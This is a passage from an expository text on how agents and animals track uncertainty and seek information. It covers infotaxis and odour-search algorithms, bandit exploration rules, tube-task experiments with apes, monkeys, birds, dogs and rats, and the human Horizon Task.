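The measure in the third step is the Shannon entropy, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the source is in cell $x$:

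$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Suppose that the source is equally likely to be in cells A, B, C and D, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the agent steps into A, it has one chance in four of finding the source, which would reduce the entropy to 0. Otherwise, three cells remain, so the expected entropy after this step is $\tfrac34\log_2 3$, or about 1.19 bits. The agent could instead step into an empty cell where it would certainly smell a source in C or D and certainly not smell one in A or B. Either result would leave two equally likely cells, so the entropy would be exactly 1 bit. An infotactic agent takes the second step, although it has no chance of finding the source there.

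A step without odour also gives the agent information about where the source is. In Loisy and Eloy's model, the number of particles the agent smells per step follows a Poisson distribution whose mean falls with distance from the source. At a distance where the mean is two, the agent would smell nothing only 14% of the time, so smelling nothing makes it less likely that the source is in a nearby cell.

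Loisy and Eloy simulated infotaxis in grids of one to four dimensions, and fewer than 0.1% of searches failed under almost all conditions. They also tested agents that kept the same probability map but gave no weight to gaining information, such as one that always headed for the cell most likely to contain the source. These agents typically failed in more than 1% of searches and sometimes in more than 10%, often because they moved in loops. To search reliably, an agent therefore had to act on the map's uncertainty as well as keep the map.

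The failures of infotaxis are revealing too. They were most common when odour was so plentiful that the agent could work out the source's position from a distance. The entropy was then zero, no move could reduce it, and the agent had no reason to go to the source. An infotactic agent tracks its uncertainty, but it treats information as the goal and doesn't ask what the information is for. Loisy and Eloy's improved version minimises the expected value of

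$$J=\log_2\!\left(D+2^{H-1}-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $D$ is the average distance to the source according to the map. The rest of the bracket estimates how many cells the agent would have to check, so $J$ takes account of both the walking and the searching that remain.

Loisy and Heinonen (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP*, give search times for the best map-based policies they could compute. After a first whiff, the agent averaged 13 steps to reach the source on a 19 × 19 grid and 34 on a 53 × 53 grid. In a larger, windy arena, it averaged 63 steps when whiffs were fairly common and 217 when it smelled almost nothing.

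### Surging and casting

A male moth that smells a female's pheromone heads upwind, which biologists call surging. When it loses the scent, it sweeps from side to side across the wind or moves in loops, which they call casting. Programmers can write this behavior as a few if-then rules that don't use a map.

Voges, Chaffiol and colleagues (2014), in *Reactive Searching and Infotaxis in Odor Source Localization*, compared such rules with infotaxis on a real robot. They fixed a male moth to the robot and used the electrical signal from its antenna to detect pheromone from a source two metres upwind. Under all three moth-like rules, the robot surged after a detection. It then spiralled under one rule, while under the other two it zigzagged across the wind for 19 seconds before spiralling. The table totals the successful runs across three pheromone doses and lists the runs without pheromone separately.

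| Strategy | Successes with pheromone | Successes without pheromone | Path length with pheromone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge, then spiral | 140 of 163 (86%) | 5 of 27 | longest |
| Surge, zigzag, then evenly spaced spiral | 165 of 185 (89%) | 3 of 18 | short |
| Surge, zigzag, then widening spiral | 123 of 146 (84%) | 4 of 29 | shortest |
| Infotaxis | 66 of 71 (93%) | 21 of 29 | between the spiral and zigzag rules |

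Voges and colleagues had expected infotaxis to clearly outperform the zigzag rules. It reached the source slightly more often, but the zigzag rules produced shorter paths. The test may have been too easy to show what infotaxis can do, since the source was only about twenty robot steps away and simulations often start more than a hundred steps away. In an earlier robot experiment, reported in *Multiphasic On/Off Pheromone Signalling in Moths as Neural Correlates of a Search*, zigzagging and then spiralling also did better than a single kind of casting, with an average search distance of 3 metres rather than 4.

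The zigzag works because an agent that has just lost the scent is more uncertain about where the source lies across the wind than along it. A sweep across the wind is therefore likely to reveal more than a spiral. The agent doesn't need to know this, because its designer chose the movement to suit that uncertainty. It only has to remember how long ago it last smelled something.

Real moths may do more than this. In *Identification of Exploration and Exploitation Balance in the Silkmoth Olfactory Search Behavior*, Hernandez-Reyes, Fukushima and colleagues (2021) put silkmoths with genetically modified, light-sensitive antennae on a treadmill and stimulated the antennae with flashes of light. They then calculated what an infotactic map would have contained at each point of a moth's walk. When a moth departed from the usual sequence of surge, zigzag and loop, the map's entropy tended to fall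 more. We would expect this if moths improvise to gain information, but the map was part of the researchers' model and was not measured in the moths. Any departure that brought the moth into more odour would also have reduced the entropy, whatever caused the departure.

### Searching with a short memory

People designed the moth-like rules. *Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence* (Rando, James and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could learn its own search rules by training agents in detailed simulations of turbulent air. Q-learning estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. The agent knew the average wind direction but had no map and no model of how odours spread. It summarised its recent past in two numbers, how strong the odour had been when present and the fraction of the time it had been present. Dividing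 the first into five levels and the second into three gave fifteen situations, and a sixteenth covered having smelled nothing at all.

How well the agent searched depended on how far back it remembered. In tests from about 43,000 starting points in the plume, the region that the odour reached, an agent with a memory of one step found the source 79% of the time. Its routes were roundabout, and the shortest possible search time averaged only 14% of its actual search time. A memory of twenty steps raised these figures to 95% and 50%. With fifty steps, the agent succeeded 94% of the time but was slower than with twenty. A memory that was too short made it treat every gap in the odour as a sign that it had left the plume, while one that was too long delayed it in detecting that it had left.

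In those tests the agent retraced its steps when it had smelled nothing for the length of its memory. Rando and colleagues then let it learn what to do instead, using a counter of the steps since it lost the odour and a reward for finding the source. It learned to continue upwind for about six steps and then cast, sweeping from side to side much as insects do.

A finite-state controller needs even less. According to ICTP (2023), a small set of memory states in Verano, Panizon and Celani's model of odour search is enough to explain the main patterns seen in nature. Verano's doctoral thesis, *Navigating Complex Environments with Finite-State Controllers*, contrasts these controllers with algorithms whose memory is continuous and high-dimensional. Rando and colleagues point out, however, that the controllers were optimised using a model of how likely the agent is to smell the odour at each place.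 The designers therefore needed that spatial knowledge to choose the agent's rules, even though the finished agent carries no map.

Networks also learn to count the time since the last whiff without being told to. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained agents whose only inputs were odour and wind. The agents were recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step. Their memory came to encode the time since they last met the plume, and this was always one of the two most useful variables for predicting their next action.

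The shape of a search path is therefore poor evidence of the mechanism that produced it. In a review of search methods, Celani and Panizon (2024) note that surges and casts appear at every level of complexity, from hand-written rules to near-optimal planning with a full map. Pausing to check is poor evidence too. Rigolli, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Alternation emerges as a multi-modal strategy for turbulent odor navigation*, gave a map-based agent the option of stopping to sniff the air, where smell carries further than near the ground. The agent stopped about once every five steps while casting but only once every sixty while surging. An agent without a map could do much the same by sniffing the air whenever it had smelled nothing for a while.

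### Where a probability map still helps

A map's clearest advantage is that the agent can learn from finding nothing. In Voges and colleagues' runs without pheromone, infotaxis guided the robot to the source 21 times out of 29 because the robot crossed off places as it searched them. The moth-like rules succeeded only 12 times out of 74, and only when false signals from the antenna happened to send the robot the right way. Rando and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their agents have to start in or right next to the plume, whereas an agent with a map can start further away and use the absence of odour to work out where the plume might be.

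This advantage depends on how accurately the agent models the odour. Map-based agents usually assume that each whiff is independent of the last, given where the source is, but real turbulence bunches whiffs. Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows*, tested such agents on simulated turbulence that violated the assumption. In a strong wind, the near-optimal policies still beat infotaxis and its variants. Without wind, where the bunching was strongest, the near-optimal policies lost by a considerable margin, and plain infotaxis, which simply seeks information, was often the best.

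Reducing uncertainty is not always a good guide to action either. *Olfactory pursuit* (Carbone, Piro and colleagues, 2026) tested infotaxis on a moving source. Infotaxis was nearly optimal when the source turned often, but no better than a random search that ignored odour when the source kept going in a straight line. The agent learned about its target without closing in on it. A mixture of 90% pursuit and 10% infotaxis did about 70% better, so some information-seeking still helped.

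### Rules that look like curiosity

In the tiger problem and in odour search, the agent looks for something hidden. Other rules make an agent seem curious about options it rarely chooses. In the earlier game with cups that pay coins, for example, the agent has lifted cup 1 fifty times and cup 2 twice, and both have paid three coins on average.

One common method adds to each cup's average a bonus that shrinks as the number of lifts $n$ grows, such as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bonus is 0.14 coins for cup 1 and 0.71 for cup 2, so the agent chooses cup 2, even on the last round. If the bonus depends only on the agent's own lifts, a reliable notice that cup 2 pays exactly three coins on average would not change it either.

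Optimistic starting values can make an agent explore without a bonus or a counter. Suppose the agent assumes at first that every cup pays ten coins, always lifts the cup with the highest estimate, and after each lift moves that estimate halfway to what it received. If every cup pays three coins, the first estimate drops to 6.5 while the others stay at ten, so the agent tries each of the other cups in turn. It appears to survey its options systematically, but it only ever chooses the cup with the highest estimate. After $n$ lifts, a cup's estimate is $3+7\times 0.5^n$, so cups lifted less often have higher estimates. If the cups pay twelve coins instead, the first estimate rises to 11, and the agent never tries another cup.

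A preference for novelty has a similar effect, because options an agent knows little about usually look or feel new as well. To separate the two, an experimenter can paint a familiar cup a new colour while making clear that its payout is unchanged, or provide a screen that shows a new random pattern every time the agent looks. An agent attracted to novelty may watch the screen indefinitely, although it learns nothing that improves its choices.

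An agent can also try unfamiliar cups by accident. If it picks a cup at random one time in ten, it will eventually sample all of them, and it will still pick at random as often after a thousand rounds as after ten. In Thompson sampling, by contrast, the agent draws one possible value for each option from its belief and chooses the option with the highest value. Celani and Panizon describe a version for odour search in which the agent draws a possible source position from its map and moves towards it.

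Thompson sampling looks random too, but its randomness depends on the agent's uncertainty. Suppose one slot machine has an estimated chance of paying of 0.6 and another of 0.5. After only a few pulls, with beliefs of Beta(3,2) and Beta(2,2), the agent picks the second machine about 37% of the time. After many more pulls, with beliefs of Beta(60,40) and Beta(50,50), it does so about 8% of the time. But if both estimates are 0.5, an agent with constant noise and a Thompson sampler may each choose the less familiar machine half the time. The matched-history comparison then fails, and a researcher has to check whether choices become less variable as evidence accumulates.

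Finally, an agent can appear to check its answer when it is only following a fixed routine, such as always lifting two cups before it answers or searching until it sees the reward. A simple test is to raise the penalty for lifting a cup. With two cups left, an agent that tracks its uncertainty should answer at once if the penalty is 0.6, since another lift can gain it only 1/2 on average. An agent with a fixed routine would lift anyway. But an agent that just avoids heavily penalized actions would also stop lifting, so the experimenter should also vary the uncertainty while keeping the penalty fixed.

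### When a count measures uncertainty

A count of lifts can measure uncertainty, just as the lead does in the tiger problem. If a cup's payouts vary around a fixed average with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the agent's estimate after $n$ lifts is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is therefore the agent's uncertainty divided by the constant $\sigma$.

When uncertainty depends on something besides the count, the count is only a stand-in for it. Some observations may be more informative than others, as with loud and faint growls. The agent may learn about a cup without lifting it, by reading a notice or watching someone else. Or the payout may drift, so that the agent can infer little about the cup today from fifty lifts made long ago. In each case, uncertainty can change without a change in the count. Even in the simplest slot-machine problem, uncertainty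 depends on the results as well as the number of pulls. If the agent starts with a Beta(1,1) prior, the standard deviation of its estimate after 38 pulls is about 0.08 for a machine with 19 wins and 19 losses, and about 0.02 for a machine with 38 wins.

Time since the last whiff works the same way. Twenty steps without odour are strong evidence that the agent has left the plume if gaps in the plume usually last five steps, but weak evidence if they usually last forty. An agent with a fixed limit on steps without odour will respond identically in both cases. Changing the reliability of the evidence is therefore a good test of whether a count is a stand-in for uncertainty.

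One of Rando and colleagues' agents shows that the test has limits. It set the length of its memory equal to the last gap between detections, so it became more patient when gaps grew longer. The researchers trained it in one plume and tested it in five others. In the patchiest of these, it still found the source 91% of the time, and its paths were less than twice as long as the shortest route. It adapted to less reliable evidence without a probability distribution, but it did track reliability in some form, since the last gap is a rough estimate of how long the agent can go without a detection before the absence tells it much.

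An experimenter could distinguish this agent from one that reasons with a model by announcing the change in advance, because only the model-based agent can become more patient before it meets a long gap. The table lists similar controls for the other rules. A researcher needs several of them, because passing one test excludes only the rules that would have failed it.

| Rule | What it imitates | Manipulation that exposes it |
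|---|---|---|
| Open after two identical growls in a row | Stopping when the evidence is strong enough | New combinations: after left, right, right, the agent opens a door with a lead of only one |
| Open at a lead of two | Weighing evidence | Reliability: with growls that are correct 65% of the time, the agent still opens at two |
| Always check a fixed number of times | Wanting to be sure | Cost: the agent keeps checking when a check costs more than it can gain |
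| Surge, then cast after a fixed silence | Searching where the source is most likely to be | Reliability: with longer gaps in the odour, the agent starts casting while still in the plume |
| Always reduce entropy, as in infotaxis | Valuing information for a decision | Useless information: the agent makes a detour for facts that can't change what it should do |
| Bonus for rarely chosen options | Bayes-adaptive behaviour | Remaining choices: the agent still explores on the last round |
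| Optimistic starting values | A systematic survey of the options | Payouts above the starting value: the agent keeps choosing the first option it tries |
| Preference for novelty | Interest in what is uncertain | Useless information: the agent keeps watching random patterns |
| Constant random noise | Exploration that depends on uncertainty | More evidence about every option: the choices remain just as variable |

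## Animal experiments on looking before choosing

Animal researchers can't read what their subjects store, as the programmer of a simulated agent can, so they have to infer it from behaviour. Many have used the same simple setup, in which food is in one of several places, the animal may or may not know which, and it can look before it chooses.

### The tube task

In 2001 the psychologists Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter gave three chimpanzees and three orangutans a choice between two opaque tubes on a platform. An experimenter put a piece of orange in one tube, either in full view or behind a screen, then pushed the platform within reach either immediately or after five seconds. The ape got the food only if it touched the right tube first, but it could bend down and look inside before choosing. Some tubes had a cardboard wall inside, so looking didn't always help.

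The apes always chose correctly when they had seen the food being placed. When they hadn't, they were right 83% of the time if they looked before choosing and 45% of the time if they didn't, which is about chance. They looked more often when the placement was hidden than when it was visible, and five of the six looked on the first hidden trial. Children aged two and a half, searching for stickers, behaved in much the same way.

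In *Information Seeking in Animals*, Roberts, McMillan and colleagues describe how Hampton, Zivin and Murray adapted the task for nine rhesus monkeys in 2004, using four tubes and adjusting the tubes' height to encourage looking. All nine monkeys looked more often when the baiting was hidden than when they saw it, and they looked on nearly every hidden trial. After looking on these trials, they chose correctly 84% of the time. On the few hidden trials when they chose without looking, they were correct 22% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance.

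These animals' behaviour clearly varied with their uncertainty, which is the weakest of the four claims. It must also have depended on some memory of what happened earlier, because the tubes look the same at the moment of choice whether or not the animal saw the food go in.

But that trace need not measure uncertainty, because the animal has a best guess about the food's location after visible baiting and none after hidden baiting. It could store a location when it sees the baiting and nothing when it doesn't, then follow the rule "go to the stored location, and if there isn't one, look". An animal with this rule would pass the test without any sense of how reliable its memory was.

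### Why else an animal might look

The philosopher Peter Carruthers and others have proposed that an animal that doesn't know where food is simply searches until it finds some, as it would in the wild. If they are right, the animal should keep looking until it sees the food, even when it could work out where the food is.

The psychologists Jonathon Crystal and Allison Foote made another criticism of information-seeking tests, known as the response-competition explanation. They suggested that an animal has one tendency to approach places where it knows there is something good and another to search, and that it acts on whichever is stronger. Seeing the food being hidden strengthens the tendency to approach, so the animal reaches for it. Otherwise, the animal searches. If this explanation is right, an animal that knows where the food is should look less when the food is better, because better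 food should strengthen the urge to reach.

An animal could also learn that looking is rewarded after a screen has blocked its view. The early looks count against this explanation, because the apes had not yet had a chance to learn this during the test. But they had explored the tubes for up to five minutes beforehand, so looking through them was not entirely new.

### Sound, effort and better food

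The value of information gives a way to separate these explanations. Suppose an animal would choose the right tube with probability $p$ without looking, the food is worth $R$, and looking costs $c$ and always reveals the food. Looking is then worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,R > c$$

If the animal doesn't see the baiting, its probability $p$ of choosing the baited tube without looking is 1/2 with two tubes and 1/4 with four. If it does see the baiting, $p$ is close to 1, but memory can fail, so a look that takes little effort may still be worthwhile if the food is good enough. Call (2010), in *Do apes know that they could be wrong?*, compared this to travellers checking again that they have packed their passport.

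Roberts and colleagues summarise experiments in which Call varied the effort of looking and the quality of the food for several species of great ape. The apes looked less when he set the tubes at an angle to each other, which made looking more effort. They looked more when the food was better, even if they had watched it go into the tube. Response competition predicts the opposite. The result also suggests that the apes stored more than a location, because an animal with only a best guess has no reason to check it. However, better food might simply make an animal more active, and so more likely to do everything, including bending down.

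In another test, the experimenter hid food in a tube out of the apes' sight, then shook each tube so that the one with food rattled. Apes that were good at using the sound looked less often. They hadn't seen any food, so they weren't following a rule to search until they did. This result supports the claim that their internal state reflected what they knew, whether they had seen or heard it. It doesn't show that this state came in degrees, because a rattle can supply the missing location, as a glimpse can.

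Call's test of delay comes closest to a matched-history comparison. The apes saw food placed in a tube, then waited 5 to 120 seconds before choosing. They looked more after longer waits, but usually into the tube that held the food. Apparently, they still had the same best guess but were less confident in it. If so, their internal state included a degree of uncertainty as well as a location.

An ape might look more after a delay for simpler reasons than uncertainty. It could follow a rule to check again after a long wait, much as a simulated moth starts casting after a fixed time without odour. Waiting may also give it more time to look. In the 2001 experiment, a five-second delay increased looking, with no sign that the effect depended on whether the apes had seen the baiting. To separate these explanations from uncertainty, an experimenter could keep the wait constant and make the memory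 worse, for example by having the ape watch several other baitings in the meantime.

Marsh and MacDonald, whose work Roberts and colleagues also review, tested three orangutans with two, three or four containers, so that $p$, the chance of guessing correctly, was 50%, 33% or 25%. The orangutans looked more often when there were more containers. This is hard to explain with a rule that depends only on whether the animal knows the location, because the location was equally unknown in all three cases. But an animal might also search more because there are more places to search.

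Apes can search for information they already have when searching is easy. Perdue, Evans and Beran (2018), in *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, gave three chimpanzees a plastic pipe with which they could lift the lids of five containers. An experimenter first opened one container to show that it held a marshmallow or was empty. When the chimpanzees received the pipe on every trial and had just seen the marshmallow, they directed 63 of their 67 recorded searches at the container that held it.

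The researchers then changed the task so that, to get the pipe, the chimpanzees had to reach to one side and give up the chance to choose immediately. After some practice, all three took the pipe more often when they had seen an empty container than when they had seen the marshmallow. None did so reliably in the first half of the trials, so they may have learned when the pipe was worth the effort instead of working it out from what they knew.

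In Perdue and colleagues' last experiment, the containers held foods that the chimpanzees liked to different degrees. The chimpanzees took the pipe when they had seen only where the less attractive food was, but chose immediately when they had seen the best one. They therefore weren't just searching until they saw any food, though they may have been searching until they saw their favourite. In an earlier study that Perdue and colleagues describe, chimpanzees trained to use symbols had to name a hidden food to get it. Knowing where it was didn't help them, which rules out a routine that only looks for a place to reach.

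### Cost and stakes in wild macaques

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, tested whether monkeys are as flexible as Call's apes. Ten macaques from a free-ranging group on the Japanese island of Awaji chose among four tubes. Instead of using a screen, the experimenter either made the food's location obvious by putting a finger in the baited tube only, or left it ambiguous by shuffling the food between her hands and putting her fingers in all four. She made looking harder by lowering the tubes, and made the reward more valuable by using a peanut instead of sweet potato or carrot. The table gives the average share of trials on which the monkeys looked.

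| Food | Effort needed to look | Location obvious | Location ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less preferred | Low | 56% | 92% |
| Less preferred | High | 29% | 73% |
| Preferred | Low | 54% | 92% |
| Preferred | High | 37% | 69% |

When the location was ambiguous, monkeys that looked were right 82% of the time, compared with 25% for those that didn't. When the location was obvious, they were right 99% of the time without looking, so looking could improve their accuracy by only about one percentage point. They still looked on 44% of the obvious trials, and 95% of their first looks then went to the baited tube, so they evidently remembered where the food was. They may have been checking their memory, or they may just like looking at food.

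Subias and colleagues argue that the effects of effort and stakes count against two explanations of the macaques' looking: learned association and response competition. They reason that if the macaques had learned a fixed link between hand movements and looking, extra effort should have had no effect, or the same effect on necessary and unnecessary looks. Instead, five monkeys tended to cut back only on unnecessary looks, and the reduction was statistically significant for three of them.

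The group results are less favourable to this argument. Extra effort reduced looking by 27 percentage points when the location was obvious and by 19 when it was ambiguous, a modest difference. Two monkeys also made significantly fewer necessary looks, dropping from 76% to 36% and from 88% to 35%, while their unnecessary looks fell less. A learned habit of looking, combined with a dislike of effort, could produce much of this pattern.

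Better food had no significant effect on the macaques as a group. The results therefore don't support response competition, but they don't reproduce Call's finding either. The macaque experiment provides weaker evidence that choices depend on an internal measure of uncertainty than the work with apes does.

The monkeys' searches also look rather like a routine. After finding three tubes empty, they could have taken the fourth without looking, but they usually checked it. Only four monkeys ever skipped this last look, and they did so on 1% to 6% of trials. On 17% to 34% of trials, apes looked only into an empty tube and then chose the remaining one, though they usually had only two tubes to consider.

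### Looking for the missing fact

An animal that knows what information it is missing should look where it can find it. Most tube experiments can't test this because they offer only one way to look. In *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025) let monkeys either stand up to look at cups from above or crouch to look up at them through a transparent shelf.

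In the cleanest test of this, sixteen capuchins chose among four cups, only one of which both held food and had no lid. The monkeys first saw which cups would be used. The experimenter then rearranged the cups out of sight and put small screens in front of them. Looking from above showed which cups had lids, and looking from below showed which held food. Only looking from below was useful when no cup had a lid, and only looking from above was useful when every cup held food.

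The capuchins looked more often when the screens hid the cups than when they didn't, but the kind of look didn't depend on which fact the monkeys were missing. Two other experiments with nine capuchins, in which food was hidden in the top or bottom compartment of each cup, also found no targeted searching. In the first, the monkeys looked from above more often only when the experimenter had hidden all the baiting.

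Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins may notice that they lack information without knowing what information they lack. This would count against the claim that they represent their own ignorance, if such a representation has to include what the animal is ignorant of. Ordinary uncertainty about the cups, in the form of probabilities for their possible arrangements, would be enough to direct the look, even in an animal that never thought about its own knowledge. But the capuchins seem to have had at most a general signal that something was missing.

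The null result has weaknesses too. The capuchins chose correctly only 38% of the time when they looked in the right way, compared with 34% when they didn't. If they couldn't use what they saw, they had little reason to prefer one kind of look. Each monkey also had just one session of twelve trials with the screens in place.

Earlier results with capuchins are mixed, and reviewers disagree on how to count them. Basile and colleagues tested five monkeys in a 2009 tube experiment. Roberts and colleagues report that three of them looked more when the baiting was hidden, while Jordan and colleagues report that one did.

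### Ravens, dogs and rats

Lambert and Osvath (2020), in *Investigating information seeking in ravens*, tested five ravens with three tubes. The birds looked into at least one tube on 95% of trials, whatever they already knew, but the number of looks varied. They averaged 2.2 looks when the baiting was hidden, 1.5 when they had seen the food go in, and 1.3 when two of the tubes were transparent and empty, so the food had to be in the third.

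A raven would produce nearly the same numbers if it always looked until it saw the food, starting with its best guess if it had one. It would need one look when it knew the location and an average of two when it didn't, since the food was equally likely to be in the first, second or third tube it tried. The results therefore show that the ravens remembered or worked out where the food was, but not that they had any measure of how sure they were. Rattling, which reduced the apes' looking, also failed to reduce the ravens'.

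Whether dogs check before choosing can depend on the apparatus. In an early study, dogs rarely checked two boxes before choosing one by pressing a lever, and they did no better than chance when they hadn't seen which box was baited. Belger and Bräuer (2018), in *Metacognition in dogs*, suspected that training with the lever had made the dogs respond automatically. They had dogs walk around one of two V-shaped fences to get a reward. The dogs could first look or sniff through a gap at the corner of the fence. According to Lambert and Osvath, these dogs checked more often when they hadn't seen where the food was placed and when the food was better, but not after longer delays.

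Studies of rats have produced both null and positive results. Iwasaki and Taniuchi (2023), in *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, trained four rats to find cereal in one of four cups of sand at either end of a box. An object marked the right cup. At one end the object stayed in place for the test, while at the other the experimenter removed it, so the rat had to remember where it had been. Before each test, the rats could explore both ends without knowing which end would be tested.

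The rats needed to explore only the object that was about to disappear. They later chose correctly 57% of the time if they had explored it and 22% if they had not, while they always chose correctly at the other end, where the object stayed. Yet they spent about a second longer with the object that would stay, and after 64 more trials they still did not prefer the one that would disappear. They may have just liked the end where they always got the cereal, and four animals are too few for a firm conclusion. The task also required the rats to foresee a gap in their knowledge, and an animal could track its current uncertainty but still fail to prepare for future uncertainty.

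Yuki, Sakurai and Yanagihara (2023), in *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, studied a more immediate need for information. Six rats had to keep poking their noses into one hole until, after eight seconds, a faint light came on in a hole behind them. They then had two seconds to reach it for water. In a control task, a light in front of them went out at the same moment, so they didn't need to look back. The rats looked back about three times as often in the main task, and did so less as they learned the timing.

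The difference between the tasks suggests that the rats looked back because they needed information. The decline with practice is harder to interpret. The rats may have become more certain about the timing, but they also moved less in general as they practised, and a habit of turning around might have faded along with other unnecessary movement.

These results are a poor basis for ranking species, because how often an animal looks depends partly on the experimenter's choices. Yuki and colleagues suggest that looking may have taken too little effort in the experiments with capuchins and crows, and too much in an earlier one with rats. The rats had to look over a barrier in a two-armed maze, where guessing was already rewarded half the time. Subias and colleagues set the height of the tubes separately for each macaque so that it would look on a suitable share of trials.

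### Uncertainty without metacognition

Critics try to explain the looking in these experiments without metacognition. In more recent work, which Subias and colleagues discuss, Carruthers and Williams attribute it to curiosity. On their account, the animal responds to its ignorance without representing itself as ignorant. Not knowing where the food is puts it in a motivational state with the content "where is the food?", which drives it to search much as fear drives it to flee.

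If Carruthers is right, these experiments are not evidence that an animal represents its own ignorance. But his explanation relies on an internal state that differs depending on whether the animal knows, and that guides what it does. He therefore accepts, in a basic form, that an internal state carries uncertainty and that the animal's choices depend on it. It is still unclear whether the strength of an animal's curiosity matches its chance of being wrong.

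A related dispute concerns opt-out tasks, in which an animal can decline a difficult test. Roberts and colleagues describe a task in which rhesus monkeys judged whether two boxes had the same density of dots. A wrong answer led to a timeout, but the monkeys could skip a trial by choosing a star. They did this most often when the densities were hard to tell apart.

A monkey could learn to choose the star for hard pictures from rewards alone. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −2 because of the lost time, and the star is worth 0. If the monkey is right 95% of the time with easy pictures and 55% with hard ones, answering is worth an average of +0.85 for easy pictures and −0.35 for hard ones. A monkey that has averaged its past rewards for each kind of picture will choose the star for the hard ones. It has learned which kind of picture brings low rewards, but it needn't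 have any measure of how sure it is on a particular trial.

Defenders of metacognition replied that monkeys kept using the star even when feedback came only at the end of a block of trials, and that they applied similar responses to new tasks straight away. In 2012 the psychologist Mike Le Pelley argued that a simple reinforcement-learning model, which learns how much reward each response tends to bring, could also reproduce the delayed-feedback results.

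Crystal and Foote extended the associative explanation to memory tests. A memory is strong just after the animal sees a picture and then fades, while the tendency to opt out stays constant. The animal takes the test while the memory is stronger than that tendency and opts out once it is weaker. The animal's choice therefore depends on an internal quantity that falls as the animal becomes more likely to be wrong, although this account includes no second-order judgement. The strength of the memory plays the same role as the count of growls in the tiger problem.

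Two explanations do without metacognition, but they differ in whether they require the monkey to track its uncertainty. If the monkey has learned an average reward for each kind of picture, only its behaviour needs to vary with its uncertainty. If it compares the strength of its memory with a threshold, an internal state tracks its uncertainty and guides its choice, even if the monkey doesn't know that it is unsure.

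The tube task could help to distinguish these possibilities if experimenters varied how uncertain the animal is, not just whether it knows. Subias and colleagues note that their shuffling of food between the hands may leave different degrees of uncertainty, and suggest comparing it with a screen. In one version, the animal would see the food go into one tube, and the experimenter would then move it to another behind a screen on either one trial in ten or four trials in ten. The first tube would remain the best guess in both cases, but checking would be worth four times as much in the second. The animal would have to learn how often the food is moved, and the experimenter would then need to test it with a new rate or a new kind of food to rule out a learned habit of looking.

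## Human experiments on choosing the less-known option

Experimenters can tell people, but not apes, how many choices remain in a game. This helps them study directed exploration, because information is more useful when more choices remain. *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced a game based on this idea, the Horizon Task. Researchers have since given it to well over a thousand people and to some language models.

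### The Horizon Task

A player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's payouts vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the two averages differ by 4 to 30 points. For the first four turns of a game, the player must play whichever machine the screen highlights. Some games highlight each machine twice, and others highlight one machine once and the other three times. The player then gets either one free choice or six, and the screen shows the number from the start of the game.

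In ordinary slot-machine games, players mostly choose the machine that has paid more, so the machine they know less about has usually paid less too. If they avoid it, a researcher can't tell whether they dislike the low payouts or don't care about information. The Horizon Task solves this problem by using instructed turns to control how much the player knows about each machine before the first free choice, so the main analyses use only that choice.

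The usual model gives the probability that the player chooses machine A over machine B:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\Delta R+\alpha\,\Delta I+B}{\eta}\right)}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is A's average payout so far minus B's. $\Delta I$ is 1 if the player has seen fewer payouts from A, −1 if the player has seen fewer from B, and 0 if the numbers are equal. The information bonus $\alpha$ is the number of points by which the player overvalues the less-known machine, and $B$ is a preference for the left or right side of the screen. When the decision noise $\eta$ is small, the player nearly always picks the machine with the higher total, and when it is large, the player picks each machine about half the time.

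Suppose A has paid 52 on its only turn and B has paid 55, 61 and 64, an average of 60, so $\Delta R=-8$. A player with no bonus, no side preference and a noise of 5 chooses A 17% of the time. Raising the noise to 8 increases this to 27%, but no amount of noise can raise it above 50%. A bonus of 8 points offsets A's lower average, so the player chooses A half the time whatever the noise. A bonus therefore changes the difference in average payout at which the player is indifferent between the machines, while noise makes choices less sensitive to that difference. Games with two turns on each machine give a separate measure of noise, because the bonus drops out of the formula.

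Wilson and colleagues found that both the bonus and the noise rose with the number of free choices. With six free choices, players were about equally likely to pick either machine when the less-known one had averaged 8 points less. The bonus was larger with six free choices than with one for 25 of the 30 players, and the noise was larger for 28.

### Why more choices should raise the bonus

The increase in the bonus from short to long games is better evidence of information-seeking than the bonus itself, because a taste for novelty or a fixed liking for rarely chosen options would produce the same bonus in both.

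A rough calculation shows how large the bonus should be for a player who wants information in order to use it. Suppose that both machines have averaged 50 points and the player has no other expectations about them. After $n$ turns on a machine, one more turn will move the player's estimate of its average up or down by a typical amount (a standard deviation) of

$$s=\frac{8}{\sqrt{n(n+1)}}$$

Here $s$ is 5.7 points for the machine played once and 2.3 for the machine played three times. If the player then sticks with whichever machine looks better, the expected gain per later turn is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is 2.3 points after trying the less-known machine and 0.9 after trying the other. Over five later turns, trying the less-known machine first gains almost 7 points more than trying the other first, when both have the same average. By this reckoning, the player should try the less-known machine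 first unless its average is more than about 4 points lower. With only one choice left, the bonus for the less-known machine should be zero.

People's bonus in long games was larger than the optimal one Wilson and colleagues calculated, so people seem to have adjusted it in the right direction without working out the exact amount.

The task is weaker evidence that players carry their uncertainty in memory. The screen shows every payout so far from each machine, with a cross for each turn the player didn't choose it. A player could therefore follow the rule "in a long game, start with the machine that shows fewer numbers" without remembering anything, like the agent that can tell from the upright cups where it hasn't looked yet.

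### Are the noisier choices really random?

An ideal player would have no decision noise in a game of any length, so the increase in noise in long games needs an explanation. Players may be deliberately varying their choices as a way to explore that takes little effort. Or they may be following a rule that the simple formula leaves out, so that its effects look like noise.

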